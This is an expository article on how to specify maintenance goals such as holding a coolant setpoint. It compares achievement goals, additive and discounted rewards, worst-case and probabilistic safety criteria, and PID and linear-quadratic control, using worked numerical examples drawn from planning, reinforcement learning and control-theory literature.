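# Maintaining a state versus maximising reward: how to specify a setpoint for an agent

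## Reaching a state and keeping a system in one

A maintenance goal requires a condition to keep holding, such as the coolant in a power plant staying between two temperatures. Planning researchers contrast it with an achievement goal, which an agent satisfies by reaching a described state once, as when an operator heats the plant from cold to operating temperature. Control theory, planning and reinforcement learning all raise the question of how to write a maintenance goal as an objective, and whether that objective has to be a sum of rewards over time.

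Suppose the coolant should be at 300 °C and anything from 295 to 305 °C is acceptable. Start-up is complete when the coolant first reaches 300 °C, but the task of keeping it in range is never complete. A reading of 301 °C at noon shows that the coolant is in range then, but not whether it will be in range a minute later or at midnight. A test that takes one state as its input therefore cannot score the task of keeping the coolant in range.

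### States, actions and rewards

In control engineering, the setpoint is the value at which a quantity should stay, here 300 °C, and the band is the acceptable range around it, here 295 to 305 °C. The standard method is feedback, in which a controller measures the temperature, compares it with the setpoint, and uses the difference to choose the next adjustment. If the coolant is at 303 °C, the controller reduces the heat input a little and measures again a minute later. Feedback works without identifying why the temperature moved, so it can correct disturbances that nobody foresaw.

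Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, describes the same plant in other terms. A state describes the plant at one time by its temperature, pressure, flow and valve positions. An action is something the agent can do at one step, such as opening a valve by five per cent. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and "above 303 °C, open the valve further" is part of one. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made of states, actions and the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the present state and action. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls such a state a sufficient statistic for the next state and reward. Temperature alone would not be sufficient for the plant, because what happens next to coolant at 303 °C depends on whether its temperature is rising or falling.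 The designer has to add the rate of change, and probably more.

A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. A designer might give 1 for every minute inside the band and 0 for every minute outside it. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. On an endless run a sum of ones grows without limit, and two policies of different quality can both have an infinite return. Designers usually avoid this with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward:

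G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and steps of one minute, a plant that never leaves the band has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A minute outside the band reduces the return by 1 if it comes immediately and by about 0.37 if it comes a hundred minutes later.

### Achievement and maintenance in planning research

Classical planning, for a long time the standard way of choosing actions in artificial intelligence, was about reaching a goal state. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes the planner as searching for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial situation to a goal situation. Kaelbling thought this method unsuitable for robots in an unpredictable world, where time is short and nobody knows the effects of every action in advance. Her programming language Gapps had three primitive goals: do(a) is to perform the action a, ach(p) is to make the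 proposition p true as soon as possible, and maint(p) is to keep p true for as long as possible, if it is already true. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) repeats these definitions almost word for word.

Both papers treat achievement and maintenance as duals: the negation of ach(p) is maint(not-p). For example, negating the goal of bringing the coolant to a boil gives the goal of keeping it from boiling. The symmetry is less complete when checking a single action. An action counts as a correct step toward ach(p) if it is consistent with p's eventually being true. Kaelbling concedes that this requirement is weak. An operator who does nothing all day meets it so long as start-up remains possible tomorrow. The requirement for maint(p) is strict: if p holds now, the action must guarantee that p holds at the next instant. Once the coolant has drifted out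 of the band, to 310 °C, maint(p) no longer constrains the next action, so an agent that should recover needs ach(p) as well.

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, instead defines the two kinds of goal over whole plans. An achievement goal must be true in the final state, and a maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through. According to the textbook, maintenance goals are often safety goals, which require the agent to stay away from bad states. Under this definition, one minute at 306 °C violates the maintenance goal, whatever the agent does afterwards.

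Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that requiring a condition to hold at all times is too strong, because maintaining something ordinarily includes restoring it after it has gone wrong. They also reject the weaker requirement that the condition always return eventually after a lapse. Their example is an agent that should keep a customer service department's inbox empty. If new messages arrive fast enough, the inbox may never be empty again, even if the agent clears messages at every chance. Baral and colleagues would still say that this agent maintains the inbox. They propose k-maintainability instead. A policy k-maintains a condition if, from every state the system might get into, it restores the condition within k steps, provided that nothing outside the agent interferes during those steps.

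Their example has two buffers that hold three objects each. Objects arrive in buffer 1 outside the agent's control. The agent moves them one at a time to buffer 2 and processes them there. Its goal is to keep buffer 1 empty. No policy can guarantee that buffer 1 will be empty again, because new objects can keep arriving. But even when both buffers are full, the agent can empty buffer 1 in six steps without arrivals, using three to process the objects in buffer 2 and three to move the objects out of buffer 1. The empty buffer is thus 6-maintainable. What a policy can guarantee also depends on the width of the target band. If the designer relaxes the goal to at most two objects in buffer 1, the agent can guarantee a return to it even without a pause in arrivals, because a full buffer accepts no new objects while the agent makes room.

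Baral and colleagues' analysis implies that even a complete temperature log may not be enough to judge an operator. Coolant could be out of band all afternoon because a diligent operator faced one fault after another, or because the operator was asleep. They point out that the usual temporal logics, formal languages for statements such as "always p", cannot separate the two cases unless the description also marks which changes came from the agent. However, their notion excuses the agent whenever interference is constant, which in a reactor may be when control matters most. It is better suited to judging a policy's diligence than to certifying a plant as safe.

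Tests of agents built on large language models, programs that carry out instructions by clicking, typing or calling software, still usually set achievement goals. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) sorts 24 such tasks into 16 in which the agent has to reach one of a set of goal states and 8 in which it has to answer a question. Most of the environments also require the agent to take a specific final action to signal that it is done, and a maintenance goal has no natural point for one. The survey leaves out tasks that specify the goal through reward alone, so it doesn't show that nobody tests for maintenance.

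Abel and colleagues criticise the related habit in reinforcement learning of treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. The end of learning is separate from the end of the task, since a controller whose policy no longer changes can go on regulating a plant for decades.

### Target states and measures of success

A "goal" can mean a target state, such as coolant at 300 °C, or a number that scores the outcome, such as the minutes per day that the coolant spends inside its allowed temperature band. A target state divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, while a score can also rank the failures, so that 306 °C is better than 340 °C.

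Wellman and Doyle argued in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991) that goals, as planners usually conceive them, are an insufficient basis for choosing actions. They considered utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, more adequate, though utilities lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Goals fall short in the plant, for example, when a pump fails and every available action leaves the coolant above 305 °C. The target then gives no reason to prefer one action to another, although the operator clearly has reasons.

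A measure need not include a target. If the measure is electricity sold, more is always better, whereas a measure based on a setpoint reaches its maximum when the error is zero. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, discusses this contrast with the researcher Stephen José Hanson. Hanson suggests that a thermostat-controlled furnace is in effect maximising reward. Sutton grants some similarity between homeostasis, the regulation of internal quantities around setpoints, and reward maximisation, but adds that one could also call them "like opposites". A regulator drives errors to zero and comes with instructions about what to do, while a reward maximiser has to find that out.

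A designer can turn maintaining a state into maximising a reward by setting the reward to minus the size of the error, so that the best possible reward is zero. The more important difference is that this reward carries less information than the error. The agent can tell from the sign of a +3 °C error that the coolant needs cooling, but a reward of −3 is the same whether the coolant is too hot or too cold, so the agent has to learn the direction from elsewhere.

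The broadest claim for measures of success also comes from Sutton. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits him and Michael Littman with the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward. Because it is scalar, temperature, fuel cost and wear on the valves must all be expressed on one scale. The cumulative sum adds up the rewards over time, and the expected value averages over the possible courses of events, weighted by their probability.

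In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) make the same division between combining across time and across possibility. They add that a reward number, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences between policies that it helps to express. If the reward for each minute in the band rises from 1 to 7 and stays 0 outside it, the ranking of policies does not change.

### Three claims about maintenance

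Arguments about maintenance and reward tend to treat three claims as one: that a one-time goal test cannot express maintenance, that expressing it requires combining evaluations of different moments, and that these evaluations must be combined by addition. The first two claims are easy to defend, but the third is disputed.

Suppose two days at the plant end with the same temperature, pressure and valve positions at midnight. On one day the coolant stayed in the band throughout, and on the other it boiled at nine in the morning and then recovered. A test that uses only the midnight state must pass both days or fail both. A designer could add a flag to the state that switches on the first time the coolant leaves the band and never switches off. This works for a task with a fixed end, but the flag itself combines information across moments, since it records whether any of them was bad. If the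 plant is to run indefinitely, the flag can establish failure but never success.

An agent following Kaelbling's one-step requirement chooses, each minute, an action that keeps the coolant in the band for the next minute. Such an action can use up what later minutes need, for instance by drawing on a reserve tank that nobody can refill. In Kaelbling's formalism, a program weakly satisfies a goal if every action it supplies is a correct step, and strongly satisfies it if it also supplies such an action in every situation. Given strong satisfaction, coolant that starts in the band is still there a minute later, hence also the minute after that, and so on without end. This inference joins the moments with "and", so the agent's success still depends on a way of combining them. The one-step requirement is sufficient only if the program is guaranteed to supply a correct action in every later situation,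 and Kaelbling says this guarantee is impossible to give in general.

A requirement that the system always stay in the band joins the conditions at each step with "and", whereas an additive objective sums one number per step. Other objectives also avoid a sum. A worst-case objective scores a course of events by its worst moment, and k-maintainability requires recovery within a limited number of undisturbed steps. When some policy can keep the coolant in the band with certainty, maximising the sum and demanding "always" select the same policies, because under a reward of 1 inside the band and 0 outside, only a policy that never leaves it earns the full 100. When every policy carries some risk of an excursion, the two can select different policies. The sum then fixes the trade-offs between excursions of different lengths, dates and probabilities, and the designer may not accept those trade-offs.

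Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They offer proofs to argue that no scalar Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the present state and action, can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those with an aversion to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues specify the conditions on a person's preferences under which the hypothesis holds. Abel and Ho list average reward, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic among the ways of stating goals that can express more than Markov reward can. They also defend adding up rewards on practical grounds that do not depend on the hypothesis, because Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, an efficient way of computing good policies step by step.

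Defenders of additive rewards can also use the flag. Suppose the reward is −1 on the step at which the flag switches on and 0 on every other step, with no discounting. The expected sum is then minus the probability that the coolant ever leaves the band, so an agent that maximises it makes the coolant as likely as possible to stay in the band forever. This objective is additive and expresses "always", but it requires the state to include a piece of history. The strength of an objection to additive rewards therefore depends, in some cases, on how much history the designer may put into the state.

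## How different scoring rules rank two ways of running a plant

Suppose an operator has two ways of cooling the plant and must commit to one at the start. Policy A uses a pump, which keeps the coolant in its band but has a 0.001 chance of failing at the end of every hour. Policy B uses a reserve tank, which keeps the coolant in the band for exactly 300 hours and then runs dry. When the cooling fails, the plant trips, which means its protection system shuts it down, and in this example it never restarts. The reward is 1 for every hour in the band and 0 for every hour after the trip.

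Under policy A the plant lasts 1,000 hours on average, more than three times as long as under policy B, but it may trip on the first day. Common scoring rules disagree about which policy is better:

| Scoring rule | Policy A (pump) | Policy B (tank) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 91.0 | 95.1 | B |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.999 | 500 | 259 | A |
| Total reward without discounting | 1,000 | 300 | A |
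| Average reward per hour, endless run | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Chance of staying in the band for ever | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Chance of lasting 300 hours | 0.74 | 1 | B |
| Chance of lasting 500 hours | 0.61 | 0 | A |
| Hours reached with 90 per cent confidence | about 105 | 300 | B |

### What the discount factor assumes

If the plant trips after K hours in the band, its discounted return is

G = 1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1) = (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ).

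For policy B, K is always 300. With γ = 0.99, γ^300 is about 0.049, so the return is 0.951/0.01, or 95.1. For policy A, K varies from run to run. The probability that the plant is still in the band after k hourly chances of failure is 0.999^k, so the expected return is the sum of (0.999γ)^k over all k, which equals 1/(1 − 0.999γ), or 91.0. With γ = 0.999, the same formulas give 259 for policy B and 500 for policy A. Policy A ranks higher once γ exceeds about 0.993.

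*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues for another step. For the plant, γ = 0.99 would mean a 1 per cent chance after every hour that the owner closes it for reasons unrelated to the cooling. The plant would then stay open for 100 hours on average. Only about 5 per cent of such plants would still be open after 300 hours, so the tank running dry would rarely matter. The pump carries a small risk every hour from the start, and would cause a trip before closure in about 9 per cent of cases.

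These percentages are the expected values of γ^K, because γ^K is the chance that the plant is still open when the trip comes. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ therefore gives the chance that the plant never trips before it closes, which is 0.910 for policy A and 0.951 for policy B. So when the trip is permanent, adding up discounted hourly rewards ranks policies by how likely the coolant is to stay in the band throughout a run of random length. Any distortion here comes from the choice of γ. A designer who sets it to 0.99 out of habit, for example, has assumed that the plant closes after about four days.

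### Rewarding good hours or penalising the trip

Pole balancing is a classic exercise of this kind in reinforcement learning. An agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged to the cart upright. It fails if the pole tips past a given angle or the cart runs off the track. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step without failure and end the attempt when the agent fails, so that the undiscounted return is the number of steps survived. Or the designer can reset the pole after each failure, give −1 for the failure and 0 at all other times, and discount later rewards by a factor of γ per step. A failure after K steps then contributes about −γ^K to the return, so later failures reduce the return less.

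If the agent controls exactly when the pole falls, the latest possible fall is best under both rewards. If the time of the fall is uncertain, the two rewards can give different rankings, because one averages K and the other averages γ^K. The plant has no reset. Counted in undiscounted hours, the pump scores 1,000 and the tank 300. With a penalty of 1 at the trip, discounted with γ = 0.99, the tank scores better, with an expected return of −0.049 against −0.090 for the pump.

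The discounting causes this disagreement, whether the designer rewards good hours or penalises the trip. If the penalty comes in the first hour after the K hours in the band, its discounted value is −γ^K. Adding 1 and dividing by 1 − γ gives the discounted hourly return, (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ). Neither step changes the order of two policies or of their expected values, so a discounted penalty at the trip ranks all policies exactly as the discounted hourly reward does.

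A larger penalty doesn't help either. If the agent receives 1 for every hour in the band and loses c at the trip, its return is

1/(1 − γ) − (c + 1/(1 − γ))γ^K.

Raising the trip penalty c from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change how the policies rank, because they still differ only in the expected value of γ^K. The size of the penalty starts to matter when the agent can gain something by accepting a trip, such as savings on fuel or repairs.

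### Endless runs

Without discounting, the expected total reward is the expected number of hours before the trip. Engineers use this measure for machines that are certain to fail eventually. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) modelled simple walking robots on randomly uneven ground. On many kinds of random terrain, such a robot is certain to fall eventually, so its chance of walking for ever is zero under every controller and cannot be used to rank them. Byl and Tedrake compared controllers by the expected number of steps before a fall, computed as an undiscounted sum of one per step. In one simulation, a two-legged walker took about 76 steps before falling when its controller had only the statistics of the terrain, and about 12,000 when the controller also had the height of the next step.

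The expected total does not show how much individual runs vary. *First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) analyses systems that, like the pump, have a constant chance of failing at each step. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of the lifetime is almost as large as the mean, and the chance of outlasting the mean is about 37 per cent. The paper therefore also calculates how many steps a system will outlast at a chosen level of confidence. For policy A this is about 105 hours at 90 per cent confidence and about 693 hours at 50 per cent. An operator who wants 90 per cent confidence should therefore prefer the tank's certain 300 hours, while one who accepts 50 per cent should prefer the pump.

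Totals also fail when some policies never trip, since good and mediocre policies can then all have infinite totals. Byl and Tedrake had a similar problem with simulated terrain that repeated every seven metres. Walkers that got through it once often settled into a repeating pattern of steps they could continue indefinitely, so the expected time to a fall could no longer distinguish between good controllers.

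Average reward, the long-run mean reward per step, scores a policy that keeps the coolant in the band 99 per cent of the time above one that manages 90 per cent. However, it ignores any finite stretch of time, so it gives 0 to both the pump and the tank. A pump with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each hour would also score 0, and making it a thousand times more reliable would not raise its score. The score would jump to 1 only if the chance of failure were exactly zero. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) points out that such jumps can make learning inefficient for methods that improve a policy through small changes.

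Researchers have added rules to break ties between policies with the same long-run average reward. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes one called bias, which adds up the differences between each reward and that average. For the pump and the tank the average is 0, so the bias equals the expected total reward. Policy A ranks higher, with 1,000 against 300.

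Another rule, Blackwell optimality, selects a policy that is best for every discount factor above some critical value. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces it to David Blackwell's 1962 work and credits Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the range of discount factors divides into a finite number of intervals. The choice between pump and tank has two such intervals, below and above 0.993, so Blackwell's rule selects the pump. Both tie-breakers assume that the operator cares about the distant future. An operator who needs the plant for only ten days, which the tank is certain to cover, would have good reason to choose the tank instead.

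The chance of staying in the band for ever is a stricter test than a high average, and whether it can be above zero depends on the plant. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a 2021 survey, reports a theorem for systems with continuous states and a closed and bounded safe set. By this theorem, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set, meaning a region the system never leaves once inside.

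*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a closely related result by looking at the states with the highest chance of staying safe forever. Each state's chance is the average of the chances of its possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero. If the highest chance is above zero, this average can reach it only if the system almost surely moves to a state that also has the highest chance. These states therefore form a region that the system almost surely never leaves. Neither policy has such a region, because the pump can fail in any hour and the tank always runs dry.

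### Fixed periods

Many engineers avoid these difficulties by judging a plant over a fixed period. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) considers applications in which a run is unsafe if the system leaves the safe set at any time during its mission, and the aim is to make a safe run as likely as possible. The tank is certain to succeed on any mission of up to 300 hours and certain to fail on any longer one. The pump is never certain to succeed, but it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 301 hours, so the tank ranks higher for a 300-hour mission and the pump ranks higher for a 301-hour one.

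The designer also has to decide whether the period stays the same length as time passes or ends at a fixed time. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) considers both options, and requires the probability of staying safe to remain above a threshold at every moment. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the controller always looks 200 hours ahead. As long as the pump is working, it has a 0.82 chance of surviving the next 200 hours, so it keeps meeting the requirement. Until hour 100, the tank is certain to stay safe for the next 200 hours. It then fails the requirement, 200 hours before it runs dry. If the controller instead looks only as far as hour 200, the tank meets the requirement throughout, because the trip at hour 300 falls outside the period.

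A constantly moving window can give early warning of a trip that scoring up to a fixed end date would miss. This is a considerable advantage for a plant with no planned closing date, although the designer still has to choose the window's length.

### Good hours that pay for bad ones

In an ordinary plant, unlike in the pump and tank example, the coolant can drift out of the band and recover. A scoring rule that sums over hours then lets good hours compensate for bad ones.

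Suppose a scoring rule penalises the agent each hour by the square of the temperature error, and the plant trips at an error of 5 degrees. A run of 100 hours at a steady error of 1 degree gets a total penalty of 100. A run with 99 hours at zero error and a final hour at an error of 9 degrees gets 81. The rule ranks the run that ends in a trip higher, because the 99 hours at zero error reduce the total by more than the last hour adds.

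Cubing the error instead makes the final hour count for 729 and restores the right order for a run of 100 hours. But a steady 1-degree error totals 730 over 730 hours, about a month, so the sum again ranks perfect control followed by a trip first. Adding a fixed penalty for crossing 5 degrees has the same weakness. With squared errors, the penalty must exceed 19 to rank the steady run first over 100 hours, and 919 over 1,000 hours. Without discounting, any fixed penalty is too small for a long enough run. A worst-case objective, which requires other learning methods, scores each run by its largest error, so it ranks the steady run (1 degree) ahead of the one that trips (9 degrees) whatever their length. However, it scores one hour at 9 degrees the same as fifty.

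Compensation also appears in a simulation of industrial maintenance. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) simulated six machine bearings that share one repair crew, using wear data from real bearings. Running a bearing cost 1 per step, servicing one cost 25, and each failure cost between 100 and 10,000, depending on the trial. Each run lasted 8,000 steps, and every bearing failed within 2,803 steps if it was not serviced.

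A planning program that ruled out failures kept all six bearings working, at a total cost of about 49,000. Two reinforcement-learning methods instead treated a failure as one more cost in a discounted sum. Deep Q-learning learned to do almost no maintenance. All six bearings failed in every trial with failure penalties of up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 still failed with a penalty of 10,000. With proximal policy optimisation at the highest penalty, an average of 1.2 bearings failed when servicing always restored them to their original condition, and 3.8 failed when their lifetime after servicing was random.

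Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting explains the neglect, because the failures come too late to carry much weight at a γ of 0.99. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation and offer no proof, and raising γ to 0.999 changed little. Their cost formula offers a simpler explanation for most of the result. A failed bearing adds no operating cost, so letting all six fail saves thousands of steps of operating cost. With no maintenance, the total cost is 7,534 plus six times the failure penalty. This is less than the planner's cost until the penalty reaches about 6,900, so neglect had the lower total cost at every penalty up to 5,000, even without discounting.

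At a penalty of 10,000, neglect scored worse than maintenance, but discounting probably doesn't explain the neglect. The crew can service a bearing just before it fails, when the penalty is one step away and discounting barely reduces it. Difficulties in training, which Lee and colleagues also list as possible causes, seem more likely. Discounting does more harm in a case like the tank, where the operator makes the decisive choice 300 hours before the trip.

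Lee and colleagues also emphasise that the planner had no failures because they had forbidden it to allow any, so the comparison doesn't show that planning is better in general. The study was small, with six bearings and three training runs per setting, and it used accurate information about how long each bearing would last. It does show that a penalty for failure has to outweigh everything an agent can save by accepting the failure, including savings the designer may not have thought of.

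### Storing the past in the state

A designer who doesn't want perfect hours to make up for an excursion can base the reward on the flag from the previous section, which here is 1 until the coolant first leaves the band and 0 from then on. Suppose the run lasts 500 hours, and the agent receives the value of the flag at the end and nothing before. Its expected reward is the probability that the coolant stayed in the band throughout, which is 0.61 for the pump and 0 for the tank. The designer needs no discount factor or penalty size. This turns maintenance over a fixed period into an achievement goal, which is to reach hour 500 with the flag still at 1.

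The same device can be written as a multiplication. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an agent on reaching a target region safely. It multiplies the reward for arrival by an indicator for each earlier state, which is 1 if that state was safe and 0 if it was not. A single unsafe state therefore reduces the reward for arriving later to zero. The planner in the bearing study also uses flags. Its state records which bearings have failed, and the planner assigns an infinite penalty to any state in which a failure occurs.

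The flag gives no credit for partial success, so a plant that leaves the band in hour 499 scores the same as one that leaves it in hour 1. After an excursion in hour 10, the agent can't earn any reward, so it has no reason to prefer bringing the coolant back to 300 °C over leaving it at 340 °C for the remaining 490 hours. Lee and colleagues' planner has a similar limitation. If it finds no schedule without failures in the 20 steps it looks ahead, it reports that the problem has no solution, when an operator would want the least bad schedule. The designer could replace the flag with a count of hours outside the band and base the final reward on that count. The agent would then have a reason to recover, but the count is still a sum, now kept in the state instead of the reward, so the designer again has to decide how many short excursions are as bad as a long one.

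Using the flag also requires a final moment at which to give the reward, which an endless run lacks. If the agent instead receives the flag's value as a reward every hour, the designer has to add up those rewards and choose a discount factor. For the pump and the tank, the flag is 1 in exactly the hours when the coolant is in the band, so the scores are again 91.0 and 95.1 with γ = 0.99.

An endless run can be tested at a particular moment if the plant has a region that it can never leave. Then, according to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), the probability of staying safe for ever is the probability of eventually reaching that region without first leaving the safe set. If the operator could bring the plant to a condition where the coolant stays in the band without pumps or tanks, the agent would succeed on reaching it with the flag still at 1. Finding such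 a region, called an absorbing set, can be hard. The 2021 survey of stochastic hybrid systems listed computing these sets for systems with continuous states as an open problem.

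## Setpoints and cost functions in control theory

Control engineers usually design a controller to keep the plant within a region, rather than look for a region that the plant already stays in. Suppose that, with a controller in place, any deviation of the coolant temperature from its setpoint halves each minute, and disturbances change the temperature by at most 1 degree a minute. Coolant that starts within 2 degrees of the setpoint then stays within 2 degrees, because a deviation of 2 shrinks to 1 and a disturbance can at most bring it back to 2. This guarantee applies to the closed loop, meaning the plant and the controller together. It fails if the pump breaks or if a disturbance is larger than the engineer assumed.

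### What engineers ask of a controller

The basic requirement is stability. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher, 2015) defines this to mean that a system that starts close to the desired state stays close to it and eventually converges to it. Engineers also want a small steady-state error, the gap between the temperature and the setpoint that remains after the system has settled. And they want the loop to reject disturbances, so that a change in the inlet water temperature, for example, has little lasting effect on the coolant. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois add that feedback makes the steady state less sensitive to mistakes in the engineer's model of the plant.

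Each of these properties can usefully be improved only up to a point. The size of the error cannot fall below zero. Recovery from a disturbance could always be faster, but an engineer who needs the coolant back within 1 degree in ten minutes has little reason to aim for two minutes, which would require larger valve movements and cause more wear.

Most industrial controllers don't optimise anything while they run. Åström and Murray (2020) cite a survey in *Feedback Systems* of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, 98.1 per cent of controllers used PID, with or without the derivative term. Many plants also have a higher-level controller that chooses the setpoints for the PID controllers, and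 it can use optimisation to do so.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A PID controller computes the control u from the error e, which is the setpoint minus the measured value:

u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt.

The three terms depend on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The engineer chooses their gains, k_p, k_i and k_d.

The proportional term alone leaves a steady-state error. In Åström and Murray's example, the setpoint rises by 1, and the plant's output settles at the value of a constant control signal. Under proportional control that signal is k_p e, so the steady-state error satisfies e = 1 − k_p e. This gives e = 1/(1 + k_p), or 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 for gains of 1, 2 and 5. The error cannot be zero, because the control would then also be zero and the plant would drift back to where it started. A higher gain reduces the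 error but makes the system oscillate more, and this system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

The same thing happens when a constant disturbance pushes the plant away from a fixed setpoint. Let x be the coolant's temperature in degrees above 300 °C, and x′ its value a minute later:

x′ = 0.5x + u + 1.

Let x be the coolant's deviation from its setpoint in degrees. Each minute, half the deviation carries over, a constant disturbance adds 1 degree, and the controller adds u degrees, with negative u cooling the coolant. Without control, the coolant settles 2 degrees above the setpoint. With proportional control, u = −kx, it settles 1/(0.5 + k) degrees above the setpoint. The loop is stable only for gains k below 1.5, so the steady-state error is always above 0.5 degrees.

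An operator could remove the error by adding a constant of −1 to the control. Åström and Murray report that operators of early controllers adjusted such a constant by hand. But to choose it in advance, engineers would need to know the plant and the disturbance exactly, and they usually don't.

Integral action finds the constant automatically. Suppose the controller lowers u each minute by half the current deviation, starting from x = 2 and u = 0. It first lowers u to −1, and the deviation falls to 1, then lowers u to −1.5, and the deviation falls to 0. The control is now too strong, so over the following minutes the deviation goes to −0.5, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, with smaller swings after that. The deviations add up to 2 in the long run, so the control settles at −0.5 × 2 = −1, which exactly cancels the disturbance even though the controller was never given its size.

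Lecture notes from Lund University give a short general proof that, under integral control, the error must be zero if the control and the error both settle at constant values. If the constant error were not zero, its integral would grow in proportion to time, so the control could not have settled. Åström and Murray emphasise that this argument doesn't assume a linear plant, but it does assume that the system settles. An integral gain that is too large can prevent settling by causing growing oscillations.

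The result also requires the disturbance to be constant. Notes from Purdue University explain integral action as the controller containing a model of a constant signal. If the disturbance in the example grew by 0.1 degrees every minute, the control would have to fall by 0.1 every minute to offset it, and the controller above would do that only while the deviation stayed at 0.2 degrees.

Integral action sums errors over time, but it uses the sum differently from an additive objective. The integral keeps the sign of each error, so 1 degree too hot followed by 1 degree too cold adds up to zero, whereas a cost that squares the errors would count both. The engineer also needs the accumulated error to settle at a particular value, rather than to be as small or as large as possible. In the example that value is 2, which produces the right amount of cooling.

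The integral causes trouble when the equipment reaches a limit. If a cooling valve is fully open and the coolant is still too hot, the integral keeps growing even though the valve can't open further. After the temperature falls to the setpoint, the controller keeps cooling until errors of the opposite sign have reduced the integral, so the coolant becomes too cold. Engineers call this windup and often prevent it by stopping the integral from growing when the valve reaches a limit.

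Derivative action responds to the trend in the error. Combining the derivative and proportional terms is equivalent to predicting the error a short time ahead, by extending its present trend in a straight line, and applying proportional control to that prediction. If the coolant is 3 degrees too hot but cooling quickly, the controller reduces its action before the temperature overshoots. But a noisy sensor produces rapid false trends, which the derivative term turns into large control movements. In the Guangdong survey, only 3.7 per cent of controllers used derivative action.

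### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) replaces separate requirements with one cost. The plant is linear, so its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the control. The cost adds up the squared error and the squared control effort at every step:

J = Σ (x² + u²).

In reinforcement learning terms, the reward at each step is −(x² + u²), without discounting. The designer can weight either term. *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works* (Lawrence and Mesbah, 2025) treats such quadratic costs as the classical alternative to rewards for reaching a goal.

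Without the disturbance, the plant in the example is x′ = 0.5x + u. The lowest possible cost from a deviation x has the form Px², because doubling the deviation doubles the best controls and quadruples every squared term. The best control minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next one:

x² + u² + P(0.5x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −0.5P/(1 + P) · x. Substituting this back gives P = 1 + 0.25P/(1 + P), a one-dimensional case of the Riccati equation, whose positive solution is about 1.13. A proportional controller, u ≈ −0.27x, therefore minimises the infinite sum. Each step reduces the deviation to 23 per cent of its previous size.

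The infinite sum is finite here because a plant at the setpoint, x = 0, stays there with u = 0 and adds no further cost. As the plant approaches the setpoint, the cost of each step is a fixed fraction of the cost of the step before. The sum therefore converges, and designers can compare policies by their total costs without choosing a discount factor.

### When holding the setpoint takes effort

The constant disturbance removes this advantage. Holding x = 0 now requires u = −1, which adds 1 to the cost at every step. The total cost is therefore infinite for this policy and for every other policy that keeps the coolant near the setpoint. The designer can use the average cost per step instead.

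Under a constant control u, the coolant's deviation settles at x = 2(u + 1). The average cost is then 4(u + 1)² + u², which is lowest at u = −0.8, where x = 0.4 and the cost is 0.8. Varying the control can't lower the cost further. Over a long run, the average deviation and average control obey the same equation, and variation around those averages increases the mean squares that make up the cost.

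| Controller | Control u | Lasting deviation x | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| LQR designed without the disturbance | −0.35 | 1.31 | 1.83 |
| Lowest average cost | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Integral action | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |

So the policy with the lowest cost leaves the coolant 0.4 degrees too hot. More training would not remove this error, because the cost function trades error against effort, and removing the last 0.4 degrees would reduce squared error by 0.16 but increase squared effort by 0.36. The controller with integral action has zero error but a higher cost, so if the designer wanted the setpoint held, the cost function ranks the two controllers in the wrong order.

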